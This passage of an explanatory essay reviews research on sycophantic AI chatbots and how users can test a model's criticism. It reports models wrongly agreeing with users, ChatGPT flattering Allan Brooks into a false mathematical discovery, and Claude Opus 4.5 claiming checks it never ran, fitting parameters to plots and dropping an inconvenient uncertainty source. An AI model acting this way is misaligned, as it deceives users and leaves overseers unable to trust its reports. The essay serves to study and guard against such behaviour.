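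Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested profiles of invented users and found a smaller but more consistent effect. Placing a user's own profile directly before her claim increased wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about maths and science slightly reduced wrongful agreement.

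How often the models wrongly agreed also depended on how users expressed themselves. When given no profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from those who seemed most open to it.

### Sycophantic or complacent?

Germani and Spitale, who prefer to call models complacent, argue that a model accepts the user's framing because nothing in its training led it to resist. They add that companies have little incentive to change this if they judge a chatbot by how much people use it and how friendly it seems. They propose measuring how often a model accepts false premises, how often it offers unrequested corrections, and how much its answer changes when the user rewords a question slightly. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave these measurements to others.

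Complacency explains why a model might defend an idea when a user wants reassurance and attack it when a user wants rigour, since both times the model accepts what the request implies. This explanation fits less well when a model claims that sound arguments are flawed, because that requires more than passive acceptance.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models' later layers clearly distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. If models simply failed to register users' mistakes, they should process both kinds of agreement in much the same way. The finding suggests that a model can agree with a false claim while representing it differently from a true one, though it doesn't show that the model wants approval.

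### Checks that nobody carried out

Sometimes a critic approves an idea because it never did the work needed to find the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this using programming problems and logic puzzles. A model solved a problem, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then acted as judge. The researchers used hidden tests and answers to determine which solutions were correct.

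The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's counts. The last column shows how confident someone should be in a solution after the critic approves it, if they were 50% confident beforehand.

| Critic | Task | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Confidence after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 99% | 22% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 97% | 51% | 66% |
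| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 95% | 27% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 84% | 37% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 96% | 53% | 64% |

All five critics made more errors by approving wrong solutions than by rejecting correct ones. Opus 4.6, for example, wrongly approved 20.2% of all the solutions it reviewed and wrongly rejected 1.7%.

Claude Opus then read transcripts from the experiment and classified what the participants had done. In 95% to 100% of the reviewed cases where critics were right, they had worked through the problem themselves and shown their steps. In 85% to 100% of those where they approved a wrong solution, they had accepted the solver's framing. For instance, a critic might check a puzzle solution against the solver's rule without checking whether the rule fitted the puzzle. Weaker judges often did even less, and repeated a participant's claim as if that verified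 it.

One judge assessed a program that printed the wrong answer when its input was zero, as the critic had pointed out. The judge responded with a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero and gave the right answer. The program contained no such rule, but the judge was 99% confident in its verdict.

When critics invented objections, they had usually tried to check the answer but made a mistake. One critic traced a correct program step by step but left out a line that updated a counter, so it concluded that the program failed. When the solver pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

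These labels may be biased. The reviewing model received separate instructions for each kind of outcome, which presumably revealed which verdicts were wrong, so it may have looked harder for shortcuts in those. The researchers had not had people check a sample of its labels. But the counts of right and wrong verdicts don't depend on these labels, and they show that critics approve too much even when no human user is hoping for approval. The wording of the request may also have contributed. In one published programming transcript, the critic is told that the review is collaborative and that it should agree if the solution is reasonable.

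Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have verified results it had not checked while he supervised it through a calculation in particle physics. When he asked it to confirm that its formulas were consistent, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. It also adjusted parameters to make plots match. For one plot of the uncertainty in the results, it left out a source it considered too large, then smoothed the curve.

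Claude also tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz had to keep asking until it found no more. His account covers one project with a model that Anthropic has since replaced. But he chose a problem he could have solved himself, so he could recognise when Claude falsely claimed to have checked something. A manager who receives a confident review of her staffing model may not be able to recognise such a claim.

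### Flaws the critic doesn't recognise

Some of Claude's failures in the physics project look more like ignorance. The most serious error was in the formula the whole paper depended on, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz took hours to work out that this was the problem. Claude corrected the formula once he identified the faulty part and told it to derive a replacement from first principles.

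Claude also didn't know which checks physicists normally make on such a calculation. When Schwartz named one, Claude understood him at once and finished the check in about five minutes, and each check revealed mistakes. In a few other cases, Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms, and none seemed to know how to apply one standard technique correctly. Asking any of them to be harsher would probably not have helped.

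The debate experiments also show that a critic's ability matters. In three of the five pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and adding it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver's defence. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and adding it had no measurable effect. But the judges in those two pairings also did much less checking of their own once a critic was present, so Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of a weak critic from that of a judge who checked less.

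Ignorance cannot explain these two failures. Opus 4.7 usually caught the mistake in the card problem when it had no note about the user, and GPT-5.4 approved a research plan even though it had pointed out that the plan had no measure of running costs.

### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results when a researcher changes one thing at a time. Training on ratings may be one reason criticism follows the request.

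| Explanation | A change that should affect the verdict | A change that should matter much less |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism follows the request | Asking for rigour instead of reassurance | Adding or removing a flaw |
| Training rewarded agreement | Revealing that the idea is the user's and that she likes it | Attributing the idea to one stranger or another |
| The checking is never done | Requiring a calculation that someone can inspect | Hiding who wrote the idea |
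| The critic lacks knowledge | Supplying the missing fact or naming the right check | Asking in a harsher tone |

Suppose a researcher prepares two versions of the manager's plan. In the sound version, the manager's team spends half its time correcting errors. In the flawed one, the team spends two hours a week on this, too little to make up for a lost day. The researcher gives the chatbot one version per conversation, with a request for reassurance, rigour or a neutral assessment. She presents the plan as the user's own in half of the conversations and as a stranger's in the rest.

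If the request explains the result, the chatbot will attack both versions when asked for rigour and defend both when asked for reassurance. If the chatbot is protecting the user, it will be more lenient when the flawed plan is hers. To find out where either tendency came from, researchers would also have to train copies of a model on different ratings, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with their grading rules, and then have each copy criticise the plans.

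If the chatbot misses the flaw however the request is worded and whoever wrote the plan, the researcher can ask it separately whether a team that spends two hours a week on errors can recover a lost day by avoiding them. A wrong answer suggests that the chatbot lacks the necessary knowledge, while a right one shows that it had the knowledge but didn't use it. The researcher can then have it calculate the hours gained and lost before it gives a verdict. If it now rejects the flawed plan and still approves the sound one, it had missed the flaw because it skipped the calculation. If it works out that the team would lose about six hours a week and approves the plan anyway, requiring more checks won't help, because its verdict doesn't depend on what the checks find.

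## How does such criticism affect the user?

Empty criticism does little harm to a user who recognises it as empty. People can sometimes allow for a chatbot's bias, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did with one-sided advice. This is harder when the chatbot's statements are all true and only their selection is biased.

### Five chatbots and one rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this with 557 people, using a version of Wason's number game in which a chatbot, rather than the player, supplied the sets of numbers. Everyone began with 2, 4, 6, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot gave them a new set before each of the last two rounds.

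The chatbot was GPT-5.1 with one of five sets of instructions. If a participant guessed that the numbers go up by two, a confirming chatbot would offer a set that fitted both the guess and the true rule, such as 8, 10, 12. A contradicting chatbot would offer one that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2, 8, 14. A third chatbot ignored the guess and took its sets from a prepared list of random even numbers. The default chatbot had no instructions about which numbers to choose. Neither did the fifth, but the researchers told it to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

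| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Of the participants who used the praising chatbot, 11.8% found the rule. An answer counted as correct only if its sole requirement was that the numbers be even, so "even numbers in increasing order" was wrong.

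People who used the default chatbot became more confident, although only about one in 17 of them found the rule. On both measures, they were statistically indistinguishable from people whose chatbot was told to confirm every guess. The random numbers led to five times as many discoveries as the default chatbot. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, though the researchers had not planned the comparison.

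The evidence that contradiction helps people find the rule is weaker. The contradicting chatbot beat the default one by 8.2 percentage points, which was barely significant on a one-sided test. Its 5.7-point lead over the confirming chatbot was not significant. But its effect on confidence was clear. Among people who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 points with contradicting ones.

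More people quit when the numbers were random. In that group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who received confirming examples. If the most confused people left, the success rate of 29.5% is too high. But even if that figure also leaves out 16.1% of the group, and all of them would have failed, the rate would still be about 25%. The dropouts suggest that a chatbot that keeps contradicting people's guesses may lose the people it could help.

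### How confirming examples mislead

Batista and Griffiths explain the rise in confidence without assuming that people are vain or careless. Their imagined user updates her beliefs correctly on each example and is mistaken only about how the chatbot chose it.

Suppose the manager is considering two theories about companies that adopt a four-day week. The optimistic theory is that output rises at 80% of them, and the pessimistic theory is that it rises at 20%. She gives each theory a probability of 50%, tells the chatbot which one she has in mind and asks for an example. An impartial chatbot would pick a company at random, but a sycophantic one picks as if her theory were true. If she names the optimistic theory, it describes a success 80% of the time.

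She believes that the company is a random one, so a success raises her confidence in the optimistic theory from 50% to 80%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. If she named the optimistic theory, her average confidence in it afterwards will be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. If she named the pessimistic theory, it will be 32%. Among many such managers, half of whom name each theory, average confidence in the optimistic theory stays at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general:

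E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here d₀ is what the users knew at the start, d₁ is the chatbot's example, and E is the average over all users and examples. The average probability of each hypothesis h is the same after the example as before.

If the pessimistic theory is true, an impartial chatbot would lower the managers' average confidence in the optimistic one to 32%, whichever theory they had named. The sycophantic chatbot moves half of them towards the truth and half away from it, so as a group they learn nothing.

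Yet each manager feels she is learning. If she keeps naming the optimistic theory and the sycophantic chatbot gives her four successes and one failure, as it typically would, her confidence rises from 50% to 98%. This can happen even if the companies are all real and the chatbot's reports about them are accurate.

### Why random examples may beat contradictions

Surprisingly, random numbers helped more than numbers chosen to prove the participant wrong. Batista and Griffiths don't report a test of that difference, but with about 100 people in each group, a 15-point gap is probably not due to chance. Their experiment did not test the interpretation that follows.

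A contradiction aimed at a guess may refute it without ruling out similar guesses that are also wrong. For example, a user who thinks the numbers go up by two sees 2, 8, 14 and switches to "even numbers in equal steps". The chatbot contradicts this with 2, 4, 10, and she settles on "even numbers in increasing order". Both contradictions refuted her guesses, but she is still wrong, because order doesn't matter. A random list would usually show her this, even if she had never thought to question it. Three different numbers in random order are increasing one time in six, so two such sets are both increasing only one time in 36.

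If this is right, a chatbot that attacks each new wording of the manager's plan may miss a flaw unrelated to the wording, such as urgent calls that arrive five days a week. Other possible explanations are that contradictions confused people or that GPT-5.1 did not always follow its instructions. A fairer trial of contradiction would run for more than three rounds, because a player who gives up one wrong guess at a time needs several turns to reach the right one.

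### A perfect reasoner and a selective chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, also imagined a user who reasons perfectly, and simulated her conversations on a computer. The question is whether some claim is true, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that the claim is true, she says so 70% of the time.
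2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot makes one statement. With probability π, it chooses whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and invents a fact if necessary. Otherwise, it reports one of its two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot reported a fact at random.

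The parameter π measures how sycophantic a chatbot is, from 0 (always impartial) to 1 (always validates the user). The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This almost never happened when π was 0, but it happened in half of the conversations when π was 1. The rate was significantly higher than the baseline even when π was 0.1. A chatbot that invented facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled the user less often than the sycophantic one.

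Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from inventing anything. Suppose a user is worried about the flu vaccine, and one headline that day reports a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, while another reports a child's severe allergic reaction. A sycophantic chatbot can still truthfully report the allergic reaction and leave out the study.

The paper's settings show how this leads her astray. When she states the wrong opinion, a chatbot that always validates her can support it if at least one of its two facts points the wrong way. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When she states the right opinion, she hears a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which has a 16% chance. So if q is her confidence in the wrong answer, the chance that the next fact supports it is

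0.16 + 0.48q

This exceeds 50% once q passes 71%. The facts tend to bring her back to the truth below that point and take her further from it above. A few misleading early facts can put her above it. In the simulations, a chatbot limited to true facts misled her less often than one that could invent them, but it still misled her more often as π rose.

The researchers next warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and she estimated π as the conversation went on. This helped a great deal. She could detect an extremely sycophantic chatbot that was free to make things up, because its statements followed her opinions too closely. A moderately sycophantic one was a greater threat, because it was informative often enough to be worth listening to. When it agreed with her, she couldn't be sure whether it was validating her or she was right.

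When the researchers combined the two safeguards, the warned user was still significantly more likely to reach false certainty whenever π was 0.2 or more. The truthful chatbot misled her more than the one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them.

The simulations show that false certainty doesn't require poor reasoning, but they don't show how common it is among real users. The simulated user can't ask a colleague, look anything up or run a trial. The increase in risk was also small in some settings.

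### If the chatbot selects objections

The chatbot in this model selects support for the user's opinion. The model could be extended so that the chatbot selects objections the user can easily answer, but Chandra and colleagues don't do this.

Suppose half the possible objections are weak and half are strong, and the user can't tell them apart. As in the earlier arithmetic, 95% of sound ideas and 90% of flawed ones survive a weak objection, while 90% of sound ideas and 20% of flawed ones survive a strong one. If she thinks the chatbot picks objections at random, she will expect 92.5% of sound ideas and 55% of flawed ones to survive, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. If it always picks a weak objection, the true ratio is only 1.06. If she starts out 50% confident and her idea survives five independent objections, she will become 93% confident, when the evidence justifies 57%.

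All five objections may be true, and she may have answered each one honestly. The warning that protected Chandra and colleagues' user would be less useful to her. That user learned to distrust a chatbot whose statements kept supporting her opinion, but here all five objections oppose the user's opinion. To notice the bias, she would have to judge how strong the objections were, which is difficult in a field she doesn't know.

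### What Allan Brooks asked

Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics, was in this position. His conversation began on 6 May 2025 with a question about pi. By midnight, ChatGPT had called one of his ideas revolutionary. Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked if he sounded delusional. According to DT Next, ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

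A week later, Brooks asked the chatbot a better question: whether it was stuck in a role-play that existed only within their conversation (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). It denied this and proposed making the discovery "undeniable".

Brooks's suspicion was correct, but he asked ChatGPT for a verdict, which it could give without doing any mathematics. He also wrote to security agencies and cryptographers about his discovery, and almost nobody replied. A reply from an expert would have encouraged him, so the lack of replies should have made him less confident. Instead, ChatGPT treated it as further support, telling him that nobody replied because the findings were so serious. When his brother thought Brooks was having delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT sent a long message with a section on why he wasn't.

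He realised that the chatbot was flattering him. He once asked if it knew what a "hype man" it had become, and its cheerful admission comforted him for a while. Chandra and colleagues cite him as an example of someone who suspected sycophancy and continued anyway.

Brooks consulted Google's Gemini twice, with opposite results. The first time, Milton reports, Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, Brooks would be a modern Einstein. This didn't address whether the theory was viable. Brooks later decided that his prompts had been leading. On 24 May, he opened a new chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be incorrect. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. For the next half hour, he passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was not real.

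Either the new wording or the new conversation may have made the difference. DT Next favours the new conversation, in which Gemini received the whole story at once. The experts' silence had also weakened the user's belief before he asked Gemini.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later used the company's tools for detecting such behaviour on more than 200 messages from the conversation. By Milton's account, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of them and flattered him as unique in 91%.

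It is harder to establish how far ChatGPT caused the belief. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. The company called his experience heartbreaking and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

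### Critics by appointment

Long before chatbots, groups arranged criticism by appointing a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view whether or not she believes the arguments. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which this made groups re-examine their views more often and reach better decisions.

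*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews the drawbacks of assigning someone to dissent. Dissent has most influence when the dissenter means it, and people who only play the part may not make the most persuasive arguments. The paper cites the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), among others, for the view that assigned dissent lacks authenticity and can make the group less accepting of the dissenter. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so it may avoid the loss of acceptance. But its dissent may still lack authenticity, because it too argues a position somebody assigned to it.

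Chiang and colleagues tested devil's advocates powered by a language model in groups that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received advice from another AI system, which was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few previous offences. The researchers deliberately created this weakness by leaving such cases out of the system's training data. The devil's advocate, based on GPT-3.5, argued against either the system's advice or the majority view in the group. It either asked questions only at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

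An advocate that argued against the system's advice throughout the discussion made groups significantly better at deciding when to follow that advice. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. The people who had worked with the most helpful advocate made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so feeling worse after criticism does not mean that the criticism failed.

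Criticism can leave users more satisfied without improving their decisions. Lee, Kim and colleagues studied 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior whose bonus the seniors controlled. About every eight messages, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the emerging consensus. Average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and one junior was relieved not to be the only person with a different opinion. But the tasks, such as choosing whom to promote, had no correct answer, so the study can't show that the decisions improved. The researchers thought GPT-4o helped mainly by making the atmosphere more open, and less through the content of its arguments, which one senior said he increasingly ignored.

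*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same team, again found that counterarguments increased satisfaction, this time among 96 people in 24 groups. In another condition, juniors could send their objections privately to the chatbot, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors participated more but felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied.

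A model can also help a group share what its members know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best job candidate, and each member had some information the others didn't. When a model addressed the whole group, members revealed more about the best candidate. The model played devil's advocate, but it also summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members, so it is unclear how much the devil's advocacy contributed.

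### Designers who felt tested

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) describes a study closer to the case of one person asking for criticism of her own idea. In the study, 45 design students planned improvements to a website where residents report problems such as potholes, then revised their plans. Between the two stages, a third of the students simply reviewed their work. Another third followed written steps for considering how different groups of people might object. The rest received eight objections, in two rounds, from an AI agent with a deliberately adversarial tone.

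Students who used the agent edited an average of 1.9 ideas, those who followed the written steps edited 1.6, and those who only reviewed their work edited 0.5. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, so much of the benefit may have come from the method rather than from having an opponent. But students who followed the written steps added fewer new ideas than those who reviewed their work unaided, and one worried that every new idea would be met with disapproval.

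Some of the agent's objections led students to change their designs. One student had planned for the website to merge duplicate reports automatically. The agent objected that residents might feel this devalued their efforts, so the student decided to add their names to the existing report instead. Another student dropped two features that gave priority to the most active users after the agent warned that the site could become a popularity contest. Of the objections they labelled, the students marked about half as useful and about a quarter as not useful.

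Han and Martelaro counted edits and collected the students' own ratings, so they can't tell whether the designs got better. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, but several students who had used the agent said they felt surer of their ideas because the ideas had been "tested". Han and Martelaro warn against this conclusion because the objections came from imagined residents and can't replace an evaluation with real ones. One of the students who felt surer also found the agent discouraging, because it seemed to criticise every part of the design.

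Before the second round of objections, students could mark the parts of their plans they didn't want the agent to challenge further. Eleven of the 15 did so, and some exempted their decision to use AI or a chatbot.

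## How can a user check a model's criticism?

Several of the design students felt more confident in their ideas after an AI agent criticized them. They could have checked whether the criticism justified their added confidence by also giving the agent a design with a serious mistake in it. If the agent had objected to both designs in much the same way, the students' ability to answer its objections would have been little evidence that their own ideas were good.

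The general method is to change something that should affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes, then change something that shouldn't and see whether it stays the same. Both steps are necessary, because a model that changes its verdict when the user adds a flaw may just give a different answer every time. Dycke and Gurevych used this method when they compared broken logic with harmless spelling changes.

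### Removing and reversing the evidence

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applied the method to agents that analyse biological data. The main test used 18 multiple-choice questions on topics such as which genes are active in which cells. One question was which of four genes marks the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon, and the answer was PECAM1.

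Each agent worked on the original data and on three edited versions, starting from scratch each time. The researchers made the harmless edit by shuffling the order of the cells and genes. They withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1, and reversed it by swapping PECAM1's values with those of another gene, PAX7, so that the data supported PAX7 instead. They confirmed every edit by calculating which answer the data supported.

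The three Claude agents gave the same answer after a harmless edit 98% of the time, the same rate as when they repeated the original task. After a withdrawal, they reported that the data were insufficient to answer the question in 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". When the evidence supported a different answer, the agents switched to it in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

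The last column of the table shows how often an agent was right on the original data, changed its answer or reported the gap after the withdrawal, and also followed the reversal.

| Agent | Score with data | Score without data | Followed reversed evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
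| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (using Sonnet 5) | 100% | Not tested | 67% | 39% |

Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and established biology, though such a conflict may give a scientist good reason to distrust the data. To find out whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents' score without data fell from 87% to 27%, while their score with data barely changed. With the codes, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyse the data, so their prior knowledge had probably overridden it when the genes were named.

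With only 18 questions, the figures for individual agents are rough. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's 59%, for example, runs from 39% to 80%. The agents were also answering questions, not criticising a plan. But a chatbot was trained on a lot of text about four-day weeks, and its verdict on the manager's plan may come from that text regardless of what she writes about her team.

Other recent work on agents supports this. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that agents investigating a diagnosis usually find the decisive evidence but often fail to act on it. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), researchers hid a record that three agents needed before taking an action, and the agents still acted in about half of cases. Changing the record so that it ruled out the action had a larger effect than hiding it.

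A model should respond differently when a user withdraws a premise than when she reverses it. As *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains, removing a statement does not assert its opposite, and the conclusion may still follow from the remaining premises. Suppose the manager's case depends on her team spending half its time correcting errors. If she deletes that sentence, the model should answer that there is too little information to tell whether output would rise. If she changes the figure to two hours a week, it should reject the plan.

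A user should also tell the chatbot that "can't tell" is an acceptable answer. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs where evidence had been withdrawn and never when the evidence was intact.

### Changing the idea

The same reasoning leads to six checks that need only a chatbot and some spare time. Researchers have tried most of them to measure models, but no known study has measured whether people who use them judge their own ideas better.

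| Check | What it can expose | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the opposite idea in the same words | Agreement with whoever is asking | Personal conflicts |
| Submit a version with a known serious flaw | Wrongful approval | Research papers and plans |
| Submit a sound idea of the same kind | Over-critique | Research plans and short arguments |
| Present the idea as a stranger's | Leniency towards the user | Personal conflicts and opinions |
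| Move the objection to an unrelated idea | Objections that fit anything | Reviews of research papers |
| Have the critic state the claim before attacking it | Straw men | No known test, so it rests on reasoning alone |

For the first check, the manager opens two conversations. In one she writes that a four-day week would raise her team's output, and in the other that it would lower their output. If the chatbot supports both claims, its support is not evidence for either.

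Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, applied a test from *ELEPHANT* (2025) to 1,000 personal conflicts from Reddit. They told each conflict from both sides and asked four chatbots whether the narrator was in the wrong. In the ordinary apps, ChatGPT-5.3 sided with the narrator in both versions of 45% of conflicts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 38% and Gemini 3 Flash 21%. Through the developer API, the rates were much lower for ChatGPT (20%), Claude (22%) and Gemini (11%), but DeepSeek's was 82%. A user's checks are therefore more useful in the app where she normally asks for criticism.

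The two versions of a conflict differed in detail as well as point of view. In one conflict, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. Some changes of verdict may therefore reflect these differences in detail. The manager can reduce this problem by changing as few words as possible.

This check can also mislead her if she treats two rejections as a contradiction. Output can't both rise and fall, but it could stay the same, so a critic may consistently reject both claims. Even a consistent pair of verdicts may reflect the chatbot's general opinion of four-day weeks rather than an assessment of her plan.

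The second check estimates u, the share of flawed ideas that survive, and the third estimates s, the share of sound ideas that survive. Neither estimate is much use without the other. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews by models and people and found that the models were consistently worse at adjusting their feedback to the quality of a paper.

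A planted flaw should be the kind the user is worried about, not an absurd mistake. It is hard to know that the sound idea really is sound. A manager could use a plan that has already succeeded somewhere, but the chatbot may recognise it and approve it from memory. The manager should therefore change the company's name and other identifying details, as Zhang and Li did with the genes.

### Changing whose idea it is

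A user can attribute the idea to somebody else and see whether the model's verdict changes. It shouldn't, because the merits of an idea don't depend on who had it. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, made this comparison with seven models and 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. They had each model comment on the actions of an unnamed narrator, then sent it the same post as if the user had written it. When the models had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, they withheld that judgement from the user in between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. They rarely changed in the other direction, and Claude never did.

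However, the two prompts also differed in what they asked for. Li and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the stranger's conduct but sent the user's post without any such instruction, so the models may have left out some criticism because nobody had asked for it. A manager who tries this check can avoid this problem by making the same request both times.

The stranger should also have no qualities that could sway the critic. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models factual questions with a suggested answer, and varied how they introduced the suggestion. When it was wrong, attributing it to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, and introducing it with "we think" lowered accuracy by 29. In *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), AI reviewers rated the same manuscript higher when its authors had better reputations. The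 University of Zurich reports that models agreed much less with a text when researchers falsely attributed it to a person from China. The manager should write "someone proposes" and leave out "our plan", job titles and nationalities.

A chatbot that passes this check may still fail others. *Syco-bench* has four tests, including one of whether a model favours ideas attributed to the user and another of whether it adopts the user's position. Models' scores on the four tests are only weakly related.

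### Checking the objection itself

The last two checks each test a single objection. The first is to apply the objection to an unrelated idea that the user knows is sound. "Staff may resist the change" applies just as well to a successful switch to new accounting software, so it can't be a sufficient reason to reject a four-day week. "The client's contract requires a meeting every weekday" doesn't apply to the software, so it is specific to the four-day week.

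*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a version of this check for whole reviews. Researchers measured how much a model's feedback on papers overlapped with human reviews, then shuffled the feedback among the papers and measured again. They concluded that the feedback was specific to each paper. This means that not all of it was generic, though any single comment may have been. In *GoodPoint* (2026), feedback from two small models was less specific to the paper than feedback from human reviewers.

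An objection that applies to many plans can still be important. "There is no comparison group" applies to thousands of plans, but it is a serious problem for every trial that needs one. An empty objection can also seem specific if the chatbot has added details from the user's plan. If the user replaces the nouns in "Your developers may resist losing their Friday stand-up", the same objection applies to many other plans.

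For the final check, the user asks the critic to state her claim, and she corrects the statement before the critic raises any objections. She can then compare each objection with the agreed wording, which makes a straw man easier to spot. The check fails if she accepts a tidier claim than the one she holds, or if the critic states her claim correctly and then attacks another one. It also doesn't show whether an objection to the right claim is good.

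### Twenty plans for a four-day week

The manager can combine several of these checks. In this invented example, she writes sound plans for ten imaginary software teams, then adds one serious flaw to a copy of each. She submits each of the 20 plans in a separate conversation, with the chatbot's memory switched off. Her request is the same each time and attributes the plan to "someone". The chatbot must answer "approve", "reject" or "can't tell", and she counts a plan as surviving only if the chatbot approves it.

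| Flaw added to the copy | Sound plan survived | Flawed copy survived |
|---|---|---|
| The team spends only two hours a week on errors | Yes | No |
| A contract requires a client meeting every weekday | Yes | No |
| The budget contains a wrong sum | Yes | No |
| The trial lasts one week | Yes | No |
| There is no comparison team | Yes | No |
| Nobody covers urgent calls on the fifth day | Yes | Yes |
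| The plan doesn't say how to measure output | Yes | Yes |
| The trial team has just had its worst quarter | Yes | Yes |
| Staff will work second jobs on the day off | No | Yes |
| The team counts total errors, which fall if it does less work | No | No |

Eight of the ten sound plans survived, so s is 80%, and four of the ten flawed copies survived, so u is 40%. The likelihood ratio s/u is 2. If the manager is 50% confident in her real plan, her confidence should rise to 67% if the chatbot approves it and fall to 25% if it doesn't.

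These figures are very uncertain. A standard approximation, which treats the 20 verdicts as independent, gives the ratio a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.5. An approval might therefore be uninformative, or it might be as informative as the strong test described earlier. Across that interval, her confidence after an approval would range from 47% to 82%.

The two verdicts differed in six pairs, and the sound plan did better in five of them. If the flaws made no difference, either plan would be equally likely to do better in each of these pairs, and the sound plan would do better in at least five of the six 11% of the time by chance. With 100 plans of each kind and the same survival rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.6.

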